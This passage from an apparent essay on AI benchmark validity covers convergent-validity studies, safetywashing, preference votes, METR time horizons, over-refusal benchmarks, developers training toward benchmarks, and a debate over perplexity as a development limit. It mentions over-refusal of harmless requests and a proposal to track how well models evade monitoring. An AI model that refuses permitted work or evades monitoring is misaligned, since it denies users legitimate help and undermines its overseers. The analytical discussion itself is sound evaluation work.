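Zhu asked whether several benchmarks measure one thing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They dropped four benchmarks that no longer separated the models and four with formatting problems, then applied a version of Campbell and Fiske's matrix to the remaining 48.

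Capability benchmarks showed convergent but not discriminant validity. Rankings on two reasoning benchmarks agreed well, but rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often agreed just as well. Only summarisation produced distinct rankings. Likewise, one underlying trait predicted individual answers to reasoning and knowledge questions almost as well as two separate traits did.

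A strong general factor would produce this result, and Desai and colleagues did not remove that factor before comparing the concepts, so reasoning and knowledge may still differ in ways that it hides. Still, the results show that a high score on a benchmark with "reasoning" in its name is little evidence that a model has reasoning ability in particular.

Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as bias or refusal (declining harmful requests), often had near-zero or negative correlations with each other. The benchmarks may be faulty, or their makers may mean different things by the same word. An average of several bias benchmarks would then combine measures of different things.

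Method effects were also large. A shared answer format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks more strongly (weight 0.275) than a shared concept did (0.138). Benchmarks divided most clearly by whether they used a language model as judge. After controlling for this, a shared concept no longer predicted higher correlations. A general factor from judge-scored benchmarks may therefore be partly a halo effect.

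Desai and colleagues also found individual benchmarks that seem misnamed. BBQ is a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons carelessly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15. Developers of commercial models often report no other bias benchmark, so a gain in reasoning could be mistaken for a reduction in bias.

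### Safetywashing

In 2024, Ren and colleagues had raised this concern about safety benchmarks in general. They used the first principal component of a set of capability benchmarks to give each model a capability score, then correlated those scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the correlations were high. They used the word "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

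Suppose a safety benchmark correlates at 0.9 with general capability. The two then share 81 per cent of their variance. If the benchmark's reliability is 0.95, another 5 per cent of its variance is measurement error, which leaves 14 per cent for anything specific to safety. A developer could improve the score simply by training a more capable model.

A high correlation does not make the benchmark invalid. More capable models may be safer in some respects, for instance because they misunderstand fewer instructions and therefore delete fewer files by mistake. The objection is to developers taking credit for such a gain, and to the assumption that safety will keep improving without separate work on it.

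Desai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion two years later with newer models and a different method. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were often more closely related to capability benchmarks than to one another. The relation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, but scores on those benchmarks still depended on capability.

Refusal was an exception. Developers built over-refusal benchmarks to catch models that turn down harmless requests, which ordinary refusal benchmarks would reward. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and predicting individual answers required a separate trait for each kind of benchmark. A safety benchmark can therefore measure something other than general capability. Averaging refusal and over-refusal scores into one safety number would hide the trade-off between them.

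### Votes, task lengths and productivity

Human preference ratings come closer to an external criterion because ordinary users supply both the questions and the judgments. On sites such as Chatbot Arena, a person compares anonymous answers from two models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, and the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one model will beat the other. If the ratings use the same units as the capability scores in the example above, a model that leads by 1 would win 73 per cent of votes, and a model that leads by 2 would win 88 per cent.

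Ratings based on votes are a good criterion for how much people like a model's answers, but a weaker one for abilities that voters cannot judge, such as giving correct legal advice or writing valid proofs. A voter may prefer a long, confident answer to a correct one.

Task time horizons measure AI ability on a scale of human working time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures how long skilled people take to complete each task, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The score therefore has a practical meaning that an index value of 154 lacks.

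The tasks differ in more than length. *Anthropic Is Going All In on Ability Without Intelligence* (forum post, 2025) points out that METR's short tasks tend to be easy web searches, while the long ones require programming skill and specialist knowledge. The horizon may therefore measure a mixture of these abilities. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that the capabilities METR tracks were also becoming harder to measure.

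Time horizons and the Epoch index show similar overall progress. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, and that growth in time horizons sped up by 40 per cent in October of that year. Any two measures of steadily improving models might show similar trends, so this similarity does not establish whether, among models released in the same month, the one with the higher index score has the longer time horizon. The forum post that compared the index to IQ adds that developers build models with benchmarks in mind, so the same distortion could have produced both accelerations.

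Field studies of productivity are the most independent of the three criteria and the hardest to use. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that customer-support workers with an AI assistant resolved about 15 per cent more issues per hour. In a METR trial from the first half of 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. The tools in both studies are now out of date. The contrasting results show how much the benefit can depend on the workers and the job as well as on the model.

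Neither study can validate an aggregate score, because that requires a correlation across many models and each study tested essentially one set of tools. Even if a trial covered 20 models and found a correlation of 0.5 between their scores and workers' output, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.77. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists the link between benchmark success and real-world impact as still under study.

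### Training towards the benchmark

An established correlation with an outside criterion can also weaken because developers respond to the benchmark. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, describe a suspicion that developers choose training examples that closely resemble SWE-Bench, a test of programming. They also quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying Meta's team used different versions of Llama 4 for different benchmarks to get better results.

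The effect of training for a benchmark on its validity depends on whether developers prepare equally. Suppose a benchmark correlates at 0.80 with the quality of models' work in practice. If some developers then train heavily for the benchmark and others do not, their training may add variance to the scores that is unrelated to quality. If this added variance is half the original variance, the correlation falls to 0.80 / √1.5, or about 0.65.

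If every developer's preparation adds ten points, the correlation stays at 0.80 but every score exaggerates the model's ability, and researchers who check only the correlation would miss this. Zhu reports a similar problem from a related study of AI prices, which used benchmark scores to adjust for quality. Removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination (the presence of test questions in the training data) barely changed the ranking of models, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but changed the price index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. Contaminated scores can therefore be good enough for choosing between models and still give a badly wrong estimate of progress.

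A higher aggregate score does not by itself show that a model is more capable. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* compares 66 older models on the MMLU examination with 72 newer models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version. The newer models did markedly better despite the harder questions. They might be more capable, or their training data might include some of the questions, and only the models' answers to individual questions could help distinguish these explanations.

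### The perplexity yardstick

In late 2026, the leading AI companies began to debate which number should govern how fast they build more powerful models. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that doesn't use benchmarks at all. Language models first learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The measure is how well they do this on text they have not seen:

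loss = −(average logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives a probability of one half to each token that actually comes next, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki argues that most new abilities come from improvements in this kind of prediction. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he calls a measure based on perplexity a possible "shared benchmark for general intelligence" and expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. *OpenAI wants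 limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on such limits a week later.

Perplexity has some of the independence that benchmark aggregates lack, because it requires no judges or choice of tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has remained informative while many benchmarks became obsolete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of several measures.

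Comparing models from different companies is harder because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. One company's software divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, which gives a loss of 0.92 per token. The other's divides it into 1,750, which gives 0.69 and puts the model inside Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim raises this objection and says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

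Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, the first is that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards for solving problems and behaving as intended. The summary lists the other two as companies' ability to shift the number by changing how they train or test, and the risk that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

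The summary gives these examples. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.90 would have allowed o1 and o3 but stopped GPT-4.5, which had a lower capability score than either. Across the four models, the correlation between loss and capability is 0.08, but it should be strongly negative if loss is a good measure of capability. These models were picked as counterexamples, so they cannot show how the two measures are related in general, and both measures have improved together over several years. But a limit has to work on the models that companies build next, and these examples show that a company can raise capability a great deal while loss stays almost constant.

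Kaplan treats the capability score as the standard and judges perplexity inadequate by it. A defender of perplexity could reverse this and argue that reinforcement learning mainly prepares models for the kinds of problems that benchmarks contain. Deciding between these views requires evidence from outside both measures, and the available evidence favours Kaplan. METR's original 2025 estimates put the time horizon of GPT-4o at about nine minutes and that of o3 at about an hour and a half. This check is only partly independent, because METR's tasks are mostly in software, which reinforcement learning also targets.

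Nobody disputes that perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. But if governments and companies accept it as a measure of general intelligence, they may believe that limiting perplexity also limits what models can do. oaoage reports that Anthropic wants to track several things instead, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are much closer to the dangers that a limit is meant to prevent, so a rule based on them would not require anyone to decide which number measures intelligence.
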